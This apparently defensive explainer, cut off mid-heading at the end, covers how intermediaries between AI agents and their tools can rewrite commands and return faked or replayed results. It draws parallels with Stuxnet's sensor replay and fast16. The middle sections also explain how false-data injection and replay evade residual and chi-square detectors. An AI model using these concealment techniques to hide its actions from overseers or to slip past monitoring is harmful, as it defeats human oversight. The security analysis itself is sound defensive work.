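# Detecting tampered AI tool calls when the results look normal: what Stuxnet implies

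## What does it mean to tamper with an AI agent's tool calls?

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that works on a task by issuing commands to other software. A coding agent edits files and runs tests; an office agent might search a mailbox or pay an invoice. Each command is a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The executor is the program, server or device that carries out the command and returns a result. The agent chooses its next step from that result, usually with no other evidence of what happened.

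Commands and results often pass through other software between an AI agent and its tools. Any component on that path that can read and change messages is an intermediary, and whoever controls it can alter a command and still send back the result the agent expected. Industrial engineers faced the same problem when the Stuxnet worm damaged uranium centrifuges while the plant's operators watched recorded readings. One proposed defence is a log-trained detector, a program that learns from past logs and flags new ones that look unusual or resemble known attacks. Whether it can work depends on which messages the intermediary changed and whose log the detector reads.

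### The path of one tool call

A model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The software that exchanges messages with the model on the user's behalf is the client. When the client runs the tool itself, one round goes like this:

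1. The client sends the model's provider a request with the user's task and a list of available tools, each with a schema describing the arguments it accepts.
2. The model responds with a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields: an identifier, the tool's name, and an input object that holds the arguments.
3. The client reads the name and arguments and runs the operation.
4. The client sends a new request containing the conversation so far and the result, labelled with the call's identifier.
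5. The model issues another call or writes a final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and also uses an identifier to match each output to its call. The identifier doesn't protect against tampering, because it is ordinary text that anyone who can edit the message can copy onto a different result.

Some tools run on a separate server, which adds a stretch to the path. An intermediary can then sit in either of two places, shown here in bold:

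model provider ↔ **router or gateway** ↔ client ↔ **tool gateway or proxy** ↔ tool server

A model router accepts requests at one address and forwards them to one of several model providers. Companies have ordinary reasons to run one. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a gateway that handles logins, budgets and audit logs in one place. Developers hold a credential for the gateway, which holds the credential for the provider. A corporate web proxy may also stand in front of the gateway. Routers can form chains, too. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) relays the case of a developer who buys access from a reseller, who draws on an aggregator, who goes through a commercial routing service to reach the company hosting the model. The developer's client contains only the reseller's address. The client runs the commands it receives through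 the router, so if the router alters a command, the client sees only the altered version.

When the tool server is remote, the client receives the model's command intact and forwards it, and the intermediary sits between the client and the server. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this connection. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries the tool's name in a header so that gateways can route it without reading the body. The arguments are in the body, so a gateway can change one without changing the header, and a check on the tool's name will still pass.

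The draft specification *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) surveys twelve intermediaries built for MCP and sorts such components into seven modes. In some modes, the user configures the client to address the proxy. In others, the client addresses what appears to be the tool server, or the network diverts the connection without the client's involvement. The draft gives intermediaries an optional policy layer that can pass, change or reject a message. Commercial products already do this. AWS's *Types of interceptors*, for example, describes a gateway whose owner can install code that rewrites the request before it reaches the server, rewrites the result before it reaches the caller, or answers immediately with its own response. The stated purposes are validation, authorisation and redaction, but an attacker who gained control of that code could tamper with tool calls without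 any further capability.

Providers also run a few tools, such as web search, on their own machines. The provider has usually finished the operation before the client receives any report of it, so a router relaying that report can falsify what happened but can't change the command that was run.

### Changing the command, the result, or both

Suppose a server holds 102 daily backups, aged 1 to 102 days. An agent calls a tool to delete those older than 90 days, which is 12 files. The call goes to a remote tool server through a gateway that an attacker controls. The gateway changes 90 to 9, so the server deletes 93 files, leaving only the nine newest backups, and returns "93 files deleted". The gateway changes that to "12 files deleted" and passes it to the agent.

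| Field | Agent's log | Executor's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | delete_backups | delete_backups |
| Argument | older than 90 days | older than 9 days |
| Result | 12 files deleted | 93 files deleted |

Each log is consistent on its own, because an untampered order with a limit of 90 would remove 12 files from this server, and one with a limit of 9 would remove 93. The contradiction appears only when somebody compares the two logs, and if another company owns the tool server, perhaps nobody has both.

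Command tampering means changing a tool call after the model has produced it and before the executor runs it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a router can do this: swapping the tool's name, rewriting arguments, inserting a call the model never made, or altering the field that marks why the model stopped, so that the client executes again. An attacker who tampers only with the command leaves the true result in place. An agent that asked to delete 12 files would receive "93 files deleted", too late to save the files but in time to raise an alarm.

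Result tampering means changing or inventing the results an agent receives from its tool calls. It can do damage even when every command is carried out unchanged. For example, if the server correctly deletes 12 files but the gateway reports "0 files deleted", an agent trying to free disk space may loosen its own deletion criteria and order a second, larger deletion.

The attack on the backups combines the two, which requires some knowledge of the server. The attacker has to supply the number 12, perhaps by counting the files in a directory listing that passed through the gateway earlier, because a wrong guess would be noticeable.

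Replay, which presents genuine data recorded earlier as if it were current, removes even that burden. Suppose the clean-up runs every twelve days, so every untampered run deletes 12 files and returns the same sentence. The gateway can store one genuine result, attach the new call's identifier, and return it after the destructive run. An attacker can also replay commands. For example, forwarding a genuine payment order a second time pays the invoice twice.

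| What happens to the backups | Model orders | Executor runs | Executor returns | Agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 90 | 90 | 12 deleted | 12 deleted |
| Command tampering | 90 | 9 | 93 deleted | 93 deleted |
| Result tampering | 90 | 90 | 12 deleted | 0 deleted |
| Both | 90 | 9 | 93 deleted | 12 deleted |
| Command tampering with a replayed result | 90 | 9 | 93 deleted | 12 deleted, recorded twelve days earlier |
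| Prompt injection | 9 | 9 | 93 deleted | 93 deleted |

Luo and colleagues write the attacker's goal as two conditions. Let *c* be the command the model emitted and *c′* the command that runs, with *r* and *r′* the honest and altered responses that carry them. The attack succeeds when

exec(*c′*) ≠ exec(*c*) and view(*r′*) ≈ view(*r*),

where exec is the action that follows from a command and view is everything the developer inspects afterwards. The second condition is the hard one for a defender, and it depends on what the developer inspects. An owner who opens the backup directory over a separate connection and counts nine files has a wider view than the agent's log provides, and against that owner the attack fails.

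The same attack through a model router leaves evidence in different places. The client runs the deletion, so its own log contains the limit of 9 and the 93 deleted files, while the provider's records contain the original figure of 90. The router can still alter the result before it reaches the model, and the model will then tell the user that 12 old backups are gone. However, in the loop that Anthropic describes, the client sends the earlier conversation back with every request, including the altered command. The router therefore has to change 9 back to 90 each time, or the model will receive a history containing a command it did not issue.

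### How prompt injection differs

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a file, and the text leads the model to issue a bad command. For example, an attacker might plant a note in the backup directory saying that the owner now keeps only nine days of backups. The model then orders deletion with a limit of 9, the executor runs that order unchanged, and the result it returns, "93 files deleted", is accurate.

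In that case the two logs match, so comparing them reveals nothing, but a detector could still find the bad command in the agent's log. When an intermediary changes both the command and the result, the logs differ, but the agent's log on its own shows a sensible command and a sensible result. A detector that performs well against prompt injection may therefore be useless here, and its test scores would not reveal the problem.

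The two attacks also face different defences. Developers train models to refuse malicious instructions, and that training acts before the model emits a command. Luo and colleagues compared the attacks on Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks for agents in ten roles, using five models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Malicious text redirected the agents on 42.6% of tasks when placed in the prompt and on 28.1% when placed in what the agents read while working. Rewriting the model's response on its way to the client redirected them on 89.1%. Luo and colleagues caution that the comparison is not like for like, since prompt injection has to persuade a model and rewriting does not. The figures are best read as evidence that a model's training does not protect its responses in transit, not as a ranking of the attacks by danger.

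In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for their defense. It protects messages against a malicious router but does not cover a model that issues a malicious call on its own. The categories overlap in one case, when an intermediary tampers with a result by writing a prompt injection into it. Any command the model issues in response is its own, but the result in the agent's log differs from the one in the executor's log.

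### Why encrypting each hop does not help

Clients and routers normally communicate over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS encrypts the connection between two endpoints and lets each detect changes made in transit. A stranger on the network would have to break the cipher or forge a certificate to read the traffic or alter it undetected.

A router is one of the endpoints. As Xie and colleagues explain, it ends the client's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the whole exchange exists inside the router as plain text. Both connections can be secure while the router swaps 90 for 9 between them, and the client cannot distinguish the provider's original response from a substitute. The same is true of a tool gateway that decrypts messages. Gaikwad contrasts this with passthrough, in which the intermediary forwards the encrypted stream without decrypting it, so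 it can delay or drop messages but cannot read or edit them.

Stricter certificate checks do not close the gap, because they establish only that the client has reached the router it chose, which is already true. The client lacks an origin check, a test of whether a command is the one its claimed sender produced. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports finding nine of 428 routers that injected malicious code, and no provider that enforced cryptographic integrity between the model and the client. Encrypting everything from model to client would keep the router out, but Luo and colleagues point out that the router needs some fields, such as the model's name, to know where to send a request.

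### How to score a detector

A detector usually evaluates a trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and results in one session. Recall is the share of tampered sessions it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untampered sessions it flags. Neither number is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every session has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

Most detectors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Crosley reports that one screening method tested by Liu and colleagues flagged 89.0% of plainly altered tool calls at a false positive rate of 6.7%, and 43.5% when that rate was held to 1%.

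Even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false when tampering is rare. If 10 of 10,000 sessions involve tampering, a detector with 90% recall and that false positive rate flags 9 tampered sessions and about 100 normal ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random tampered session above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every tampered session scores above every normal one. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If every tampered session scores above 95% of normal sessions and below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches no tampering at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 5%.

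## How did Stuxnet hide what it was doing?

Stuxnet is a computer worm built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Its code ran inside the plant's industrial controllers, between the control program and the equipment. The gateway in the backup example has the same position. Stuxnet used that position in the same way, sending its own commands to the equipment while returning false readings to the people and programs in charge.

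The worm contained two separate attacks. Most accounts describe the later one, from 2009, which changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. The earlier one closed valves. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) rates the valve attack as about ten times as complex as the rotor attack, and its concealment was much more thorough.

### A recording in place of the sensors

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, piped together in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges broke often, so Iran built a protection system that could isolate a failing centrifuge and release excess gas through an exhaust valve. Siemens S7-417 controllers ran this system, each handling up to six cascades.

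The program on such a controller doesn't deal with sensors and valves directly. As Langner explained in an earlier post, it works on process images, which are areas of memory holding copies of the inputs and outputs. The controller repeats a short cycle:

1. It copies the output image to the physical outputs, which moves the valves.
2. It reads the sensors and stores their values in the input image.
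3. It runs the control program, which reads the input image and writes new commands to the output image.

On this family of controllers, a programmer can switch off the automatic copying and do it in code instead, which is what Stuxnet did. Most of the time it copied every value correctly, so the plant ran as before and there was no discrepancy to find. But code on the controller can also overwrite the input image, which is the control program's only source of information about the plant.

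Stuxnet waited for a quiet period before it attacked. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec analysis of the oldest known version, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues list the conditions. The valves had to stay unchanged for 300 readings in a row, most pressures had to be within their expected range, and the cascades had to have been running for long enough. Meeting all of these conditions could take about 30 days. The code then took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart. Langner's report also gives 21 seconds. Some accounts say 21 days, perhaps because of the long wait beforehand.

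During the attack, Stuxnet fed the control program the 21 seconds of recorded sensor values in a loop. The operators' screens and the alarm software depended on the same values, so they also showed normal operation. The control program kept issuing commands, but none reached the equipment. The attack code read the real sensors and operated the valves itself. In each cascade it attacked, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges, including every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose.

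The exhaust valves should have released that pressure. Separate controllers, one for each stage, operated the valves using readings from their own pressure sensors rather than the looped recording. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of those sensors so that the separate controllers interpreted any pressure as normal. The compromised controller had a data link to this second safeguard and could change its settings.

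In another post, Langner describes the result as denial of control combined with denial of view. Either one alone would have left the operators some chance. If they had lost only control, they could have seen the true pressure and raised an alarm, much as the owner of the backups could after reading "93 files deleted". They would have lacked true readings if they had lost only their view, but nobody else would have been closing valves. They lost both, and the attack code was the only component that had the true readings.

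Langner also points out that the method of concealment is generic. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz to damage a centrifuge without immediately wrecking it, but they needed almost none to hide the attack from the operators, because Stuxnet replayed readings it had recorded at the plant.

A replay like this passes a test of normality because it consists of normal readings from the plant's own sensors, which the attack code chose an uneventful moment to record. A detector trained on months of plant logs could well have rated the replayed data as more typical than much of its training data. Langner calls the replay "realistic footage" with no relation to what the sensors were measuring at the time. The readings were wrong only in their timing, and a reading does not contain proof of when a sensor took it.

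The loop's obvious weakness was repetition. An attack could last a little over two hours, long enough for the 21-second recording to repeat about 350 times. Real sensor noise doesn't repeat exactly, so someone checking for repeats might have noticed. A longer recording would make them harder to spot, but control engineers have worked out other ways to expose a replay.

### The rotor-speed attack was easier to notice

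The 2009 attack targeted different, smaller controllers, which set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. About once a month, it sent commands to change the rotors' speed, alternating between two patterns. The first raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The second told the rotors to slow to 120 and speed back up, over 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain critical speeds, and each pass can break them.

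According to Langner, the code on these controllers suspended the normal control program instead of making a recording. The suspended program stopped updating the speeds stored in memory, so any screen that read that memory would have displayed the speed from just before the attack. A frozen number was good enough because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, and an operator would expect to see the same figure all day. The valve attack needed a recording because pressure fluctuates.

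*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) gives a different account, in which the worm stored earlier motor frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the rotor-speed attack replayed its inputs. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Langner describes code on the controller, while the dossier describes a library on the Windows computers that communicated with it. In both accounts, the operators would have seen a normal speed.

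The same Windows library hid the malicious code from engineers. When someone used the Siemens software to read a controller's program, the library returned a clean copy of any infected part and left Stuxnet's blocks out of the list. An engineer who inspected the controller with this standard tool would have found nothing wrong.

| | Valve attack | Rotor-speed attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal control program | Ran on looped readings | Suspended |
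| Operators' screens | The same loop | Normal speeds, if they displayed speed at all |
| Separate protection | Pressure controllers, probably miscalibrated | Cascade protection system still working |
| Length of one attack | Up to a little over two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |

The later attack could have been detected in several ways. Langner thinks experienced engineers would sooner or later have noticed that their control program stopped for up to an hour at a time, provided they had some reason to look. The infected monitoring computers also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have existed, and that traffic was unmistakable in a laboratory. The simplest clue was the sound of the rotors, which reached technicians without passing through any software. Anyone in the hall who had taken off their ear protection could have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed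 up again.

### What people outside the control room saw

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the removal of broken centrifuges from the hall. According to the opening of Kim Zetter's book on the worm, reproduced in *Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014), the agency had cameras outside each centrifuge room, and its inspectors visited about twice a month. Workers had to line up discarded centrifuges for inspection before removing them, and the inspectors recorded the number. The cameras did not depend on the plant's controllers. Inspectors collected the images themselves, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz*, the camera cases were designed to reveal tampering.

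In January 2010, IAEA officials realised that Iran was replacing centrifuges far faster than usual. Iran had about 8,700 installed and normally replaced up to 10% a year, or around 800. Diplomats told reporters that Iran had replaced 900 to 1,000 within a few weeks or months. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the agency's safeguards division, guessed that the number was 2,000.

The inspectors could tell from the count that something was breaking centrifuges, but not what. Iran did not have to explain the replacements, and the inspectors' job was to track uranium, not faulty equipment. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, another extract from Zetter's book, says the cause apparently mystified the Iranian technicians as much as the inspectors. Centrifuges had always failed at Natanz. The protection system's screens marked a disconnected one with a grey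 dot, and grey dots were so common that they appeared in official press photographs.

Production figures would also have misled anyone using them to judge the plant's health. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, even as Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the damage, since a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together. Langner is similarly cautious, noting that nobody knows how many controllers the worm infected.

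The worm came to light on 17 June 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported malware that spread between Windows computers through a flaw in how they handled shortcut files. The attackers had given the later version several ways to copy itself, along with stolen digital certificates, and by September it had infected about 100,000 computers. This spread made it conspicuous to antivirus researchers. Symantec did not report until August that the worm could also insert and hide code on industrial controllers. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, instead said that Iran's own vigilance had caught the virus before it did harm, though President Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

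The valve version, the better hidden of the two attacks, stayed unknown for longer. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered if the attackers had not left its dormant code in the later version. The public record probably understates how often this kind of sabotage works, because people learn of the cases in which the attackers were careless.

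### fast16 and the second computer

An older sabotage program, fast16, falsified calculations instead of sensor readings. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, revealed it in April in *fast16* (2026) and dates its core components to 2005. Like Stuxnet's first version, the main file had been on VirusTotal for years, and almost no scanner flagged it.

fast16 included a Windows driver that changed the code of selected programs in memory as they loaded. It used 101 rules to find the instructions to change. When SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for code matching these rules, fewer than ten files matched two or more, and those were tools for precise calculation in fields such as structural engineering and physics. Most of the changes redirected the program's flow, but one inserted arithmetic that rescaled the program's internal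 values. The user would run a familiar simulation and receive a plausible but wrong answer. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a correct tool call to a compromised executor, which is harder to defend against than a compromised intermediary.

An engineer who doubts a result can rerun the calculation on another computer, and SentinelLABS notes that checking on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. But fast16 could also copy itself to other Windows machines on the network, using weak or default administrator passwords. If the second computer was on the same network, it might be infected too and return the same wrong answer, which would make the engineer more confident in it.

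Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, as targets, and concluded that the attackers meant to tamper with simulations of nuclear detonations. The tampering began only in full-scale runs with high explosives, once the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion. A user testing the software on an everyday problem would have got correct answers. In two of the three methods, the false values departed gradually from the true ones as the density rose.

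Symantec doubts that the deception was perfect. The malware altered single output values, so other quantities that depended on them might no longer have agreed, and an expert could have noticed. The malware's rules cover up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec conjectures that users may have seen strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then added rules for it. Nobody has published an account from the users' side.

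No one has established who wrote fast16, either. SentinelLABS considers it the work of a state but does not name one. The name fast16 appears in a leaked US National Security Agency list of software that the agency's operators were told to leave alone if they came across it. That suggests the agency knew about fast16, but not necessarily that it wrote it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin" and says it was deployed against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026) says only that it is plausible Iran was relying on software such as LS-DYNA at the time.

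A second check is of little use if the attacker controls it too. The second computer, the pressure controllers at Natanz, and the Siemens software for inspecting a controller all looked like separate sources of evidence, but the malware could tamper with each of them. Stuxnet could not change the IAEA's count of discarded centrifuges, although that count was crude and slow and did not show why the centrifuges had been discarded.

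An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it receives "12 files deleted" and asks for a list of the remaining backups to make sure. If that request goes through the same gateway, the gateway can return 90 file names when only nine files exist. The extra check makes the attacker's job harder, because the two false answers have to agree. But if they do, the agent's log will contain two pieces of evidence from the attacker that the deletion went well.

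## When can false readings be detected in an industrial plant?

An extra reading exposes a false one only if the attacker cannot change both. Control engineers have worked out how much an attacker must know and change to keep all of a plant's readings consistent. In the simplest case, a detector compares meters with each other at a single moment. In a running plant, it can also compare the readings with the controller's commands, so the attacker has more to falsify.

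### Comparing meters with each other

Large plants usually have more meters than unknown quantities. For example, the operators of a power grid need to know the voltage angle at each junction, because differences in voltage angle determine how power flows. They have meters for the power entering at each junction and the power flowing along each line. These readings overlap, so software can calculate the voltage angles from them and then check how well the readings fit those angles.

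Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between readings and state as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the state, a list of *n* unknown quantities. *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, and *e* is the list of their errors. *H* is a matrix with one row per meter, and *Hx* is what the meters would read in state *x* if they had no errors. In a grid, *H* depends on which lines connect which junctions and on the electrical properties of those lines. The relation is a linear approximation, which engineers often use because the full equations take much longer to solve.

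The software looks for the state that fits the readings best. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the fitted ones, with more weight on the more accurate meters. The solution is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* contains the weights. The residual is whatever the fit leaves over, *z* − *Hx̂*. A detector calculates the overall size of the residual and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. When meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the weighted sum of squared residuals follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore choose the threshold to give whatever false alarm rate they want.

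Suppose a pipe has two equally accurate meters, with no branch between them. The only unknown is the flow, which both meters measure directly, so *H* is a column of two ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. If the meters read 10.1 and 9.9 litres per second, the estimate is 10 and the residuals are +0.1 and −0.1.

If an attacker adds 3 to one meter's reading, the readings become 13.1 and 9.9, the estimate moves to 11.5, and the residuals grow from ±0.1 to ±1.6. If the attacker adds 3 to both readings, they become 13.1 and 12.9, and the estimate moves to 13. The estimate is now wrong by 3 instead of 1.5, but the residuals are ±0.1, the same as before the attack.

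### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

The same thing can happen with any number of meters. Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings, and that *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*. The estimate depends linearly on the readings, so it moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *a*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = (*z* − *Hx̂*) + (*a* − *Hc*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

In false-data injection, the attacker chooses any *c* and changes each meter's reading by the amount it would have changed if the true state had moved by *c*. In the pipe example, *c* is 3 and *a* is (3, 3). If the original readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold.

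The methods grid engineers already had for finding several bad readings with related errors do not cover this case. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that those methods all begin with the same residual test. They were designed for faulty meters, whose readings would match the same false state only by chance.

The attacker needs to know *H*, which power companies usually keep confidential, although a commercial mapping service covered the major lines and substations of the North American grid. The attacker also has to control the right meters. A hidden attack is always possible with control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters. That is more than 800 meters in the largest grid in the study, a standard simulated network with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. But when the simulated attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, a hidden attack was still possible in about 60% of trials. An attacker who could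 choose which meters to control needed only 4 for a hidden attack, and in most cases 10 to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

An attacker needs to alter only a few meters because each meter's reading depends on only a few quantities. If the attacker fakes a change in the voltage angle at one junction, only the meters there and at neighbouring junctions should show a difference. The other thousand or so should read the same as before, so their true readings are consistent with the false ones.

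These results concern the linear approximation. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual tests can also fail with the full, nonlinear equations for alternating current. The possible error-free readings then form a curved surface instead of a flat one, and a false set of readings that stays on the surface can look like normal data. Xiao and Weng give a method for constructing such readings and conclude that grids need defences beyond consistency checks.

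### Protecting the right meters

Suppose the pipe also has a third meter that the attacker can't reach, and it reads 10.0. The attacker again adds 3 to the other two. The readings are 13.1, 12.9 and 10.0, the estimate is 12, and the residuals are 1.1, 0.9 and −2.0. The sum of their squares rises from 0.02 to 6.02, which would exceed any reasonable alarm threshold.

The operator then has to decide which meter is wrong. A traditional routine discards the reading with the largest residual and repeats the calculation. Here it would discard the correct reading, which comes from the protected third meter. The estimate would then be 13, with residuals of ±0.1, and the alarm would stop. The third meter helps only if the operator knows it is protected and believes it over the other two.

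The formula also shows how much protection is enough. A hidden attack cannot change the protected meters' readings, so *Hc* must be zero in their rows. If those meters alone could determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, which means no attack. The pipe has one unknown, so one protected meter is enough. A grid with 299 unknown angles would need at least 299 protected meters, in suitable places. Protecting fewer rules out some hidden attacks but not others, so the operator has to decide which errors would do the most harm.

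### Why replay works on a running plant

Readings from a running plant should be consistent with each other and with the commands sent to the plant. If a controller opened a valve a minute ago, the flow should have risen. False-data injection doesn't account for these commands. Garcia, Sadeghi and colleagues (2017) note in *Hey, My Malware Knows Physics!* that the false state may therefore differ from what operators expect after a command, which would reveal the attack.

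Replay often gets past the same check, even though the recorded readings followed earlier commands rather than the current ones. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli explained why in 2009, a year before Stuxnet came to light. An abstract for a talk by Sinopoli in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* describes the attack as common and natural, and compares it to intruders replaying security video.

The analysis describes a plant by two equations, which apply at each time step *k*:

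*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ
*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes without intervention, *B* describes the effect of the command *u*, and *w* is random disturbance. The readings *y* depend on the state through *C*, which has the role that *H* had before, and *v* is measurement noise. At every step the control software does the following:

1. It predicts the new readings from its last estimate of the state and its last command.
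2. It subtracts the prediction from the readings it receives, which gives the residual.
3. It corrects its estimate by *K* times the residual. This combination of prediction and correction is a Kalman filter.
4. It calculates the next command as *L* times the new estimate.

A chi-square detector squares the residuals, scales them by their usual variance and adds them up over the last *T* steps. With *m* sensors and no attack, the total averages *mT*. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

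During a replay, the software receives readings from an earlier period. It processes them by the same rules as it did then, so the only difference between its predictions now and its predictions at the corresponding moments in the recording comes from where it started. Call this difference *d*. It evolves as

*d*ₖ₊₁ = *Md*ₖ, where *M* = (*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*)

and *I* is the identity matrix. If *M* is stable, repeated multiplication by it shrinks any difference towards zero. The predictions converge on those from the recording, and so do the residuals, which were normal at the time. The detector then raises alarms at the same rate as it would without an attack. If *M* is unstable, the difference grows, and the chance of an alarm approaches 100%. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of this field, give both results.

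If an attacker replays recorded readings, they conflict with the controller's commands only briefly. The controller calculates its commands from the readings, so it soon issues the same commands it issued when the readings were recorded. The attacker therefore doesn't need to understand the plant to make the readings and commands match.

The initial difference can shrink quickly. In a plant with one state variable, if *A*, *B*, *C*, the noise variances, and the designers' weights on deviation and control effort all equal 1, the best values of *K* and *L* are 0.62 and −0.62, and *M* is 0.146. Only 0.3% of the initial difference then remains after three steps. Engineers could choose values of *K* and *L* that make *M* unstable, but the output of such a controller would also grow without limit if a sensor merely froze.

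### Secret variation in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed that the controller add a small, secret random amount to every command, a technique engineers now call a physical watermark. The software can use the added amount to predict the plant's response. A replayed recording contains the response to earlier random amounts and lacks the response to the current ones, and both differences appear in the residual. An AI agent's owner would similarly need calls whose true results vary in a way that an old result would not match.

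The method has a cost, because a random disturbance makes the plant deviate from what its designers intended. They measure performance by a cost *J*, a weighted average of squared deviations and squared control effort. If the watermark has covariance *Q*, the cost rises by

Δ*J* = tr[(*V* + *B*ᵀ*SB*)*Q*]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, *V* is the weight on control effort, and *S* measures the long-run cost of a deviation. Under replay, the average of the chi-square total rises, for each time step in the window, by

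2 tr(*C*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*CU*)

Here *R* is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation, and *U* is the accumulated effect of the watermark on the predictions and satisfies *U* = *MUM*ᵀ + *BQB*ᵀ. The factor of 2 comes from the two mismatches. Both the loss of control performance and the rise in the detector's average are proportional to the strength of the watermark.

In the plant with one state variable, *J* is 2.24 without a watermark. A watermark with variance *q* adds 2.62*q* to *J* and 0.78*q* to the chi-square average per step, which is normally 1. The table shows the approximate effect on a detector with a 5% false alarm rate, once the initial difference has died away.

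| Increase in control cost | Chi-square average per step during replay | Detection rate, 10-step window | Detection rate, 100-step window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.07 | 7% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 1.67 | 36% | 97% |

A weak watermark on this plant does little to reveal an attack, and even one that doubles the control cost takes time to work. Longer detection windows help only if the plant can survive the attack for that long. The figures will differ between plants, but the trade-off remains. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes its countermeasures as giving up control performance to improve the chance of detection.

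A chi-square detector also wastes information because it measures only the size of the residuals. The defender knows each random amount the controller added, so they can calculate how a replay should shift the residual at each step. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a test that uses this knowledge to distinguish a replay from normal operation, with the highest possible probability of detection for a given false alarm rate.

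Others have tried to reduce the burden of watermarking. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit how often the controller adds a watermark. Their method keeps a running probability that an attack is under way, adding the watermark when that probability crosses one threshold and raising an alarm when it crosses another. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise*, a 2015 conference paper, avoids the watermark by examining the frequency content of the signals, in systems whose controllers are stable. Most of this work assumes linear plants, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) addresses nonlinear ones.

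Another approach puts the watermark on the readings. A filter at the sensor alters each reading before it enters the network, and a matching filter at the controller restores it. This multiplicative watermark doesn't affect control performance when there is no attack, but it requires a device at the sensor that the attacker cannot bypass.

All of these methods assume that the attacker only repeats old data. According to the survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against adversaries with knowledge of the physical system, and proposed using several watermarks instead of one.

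### Covert attacks calculate the expected response

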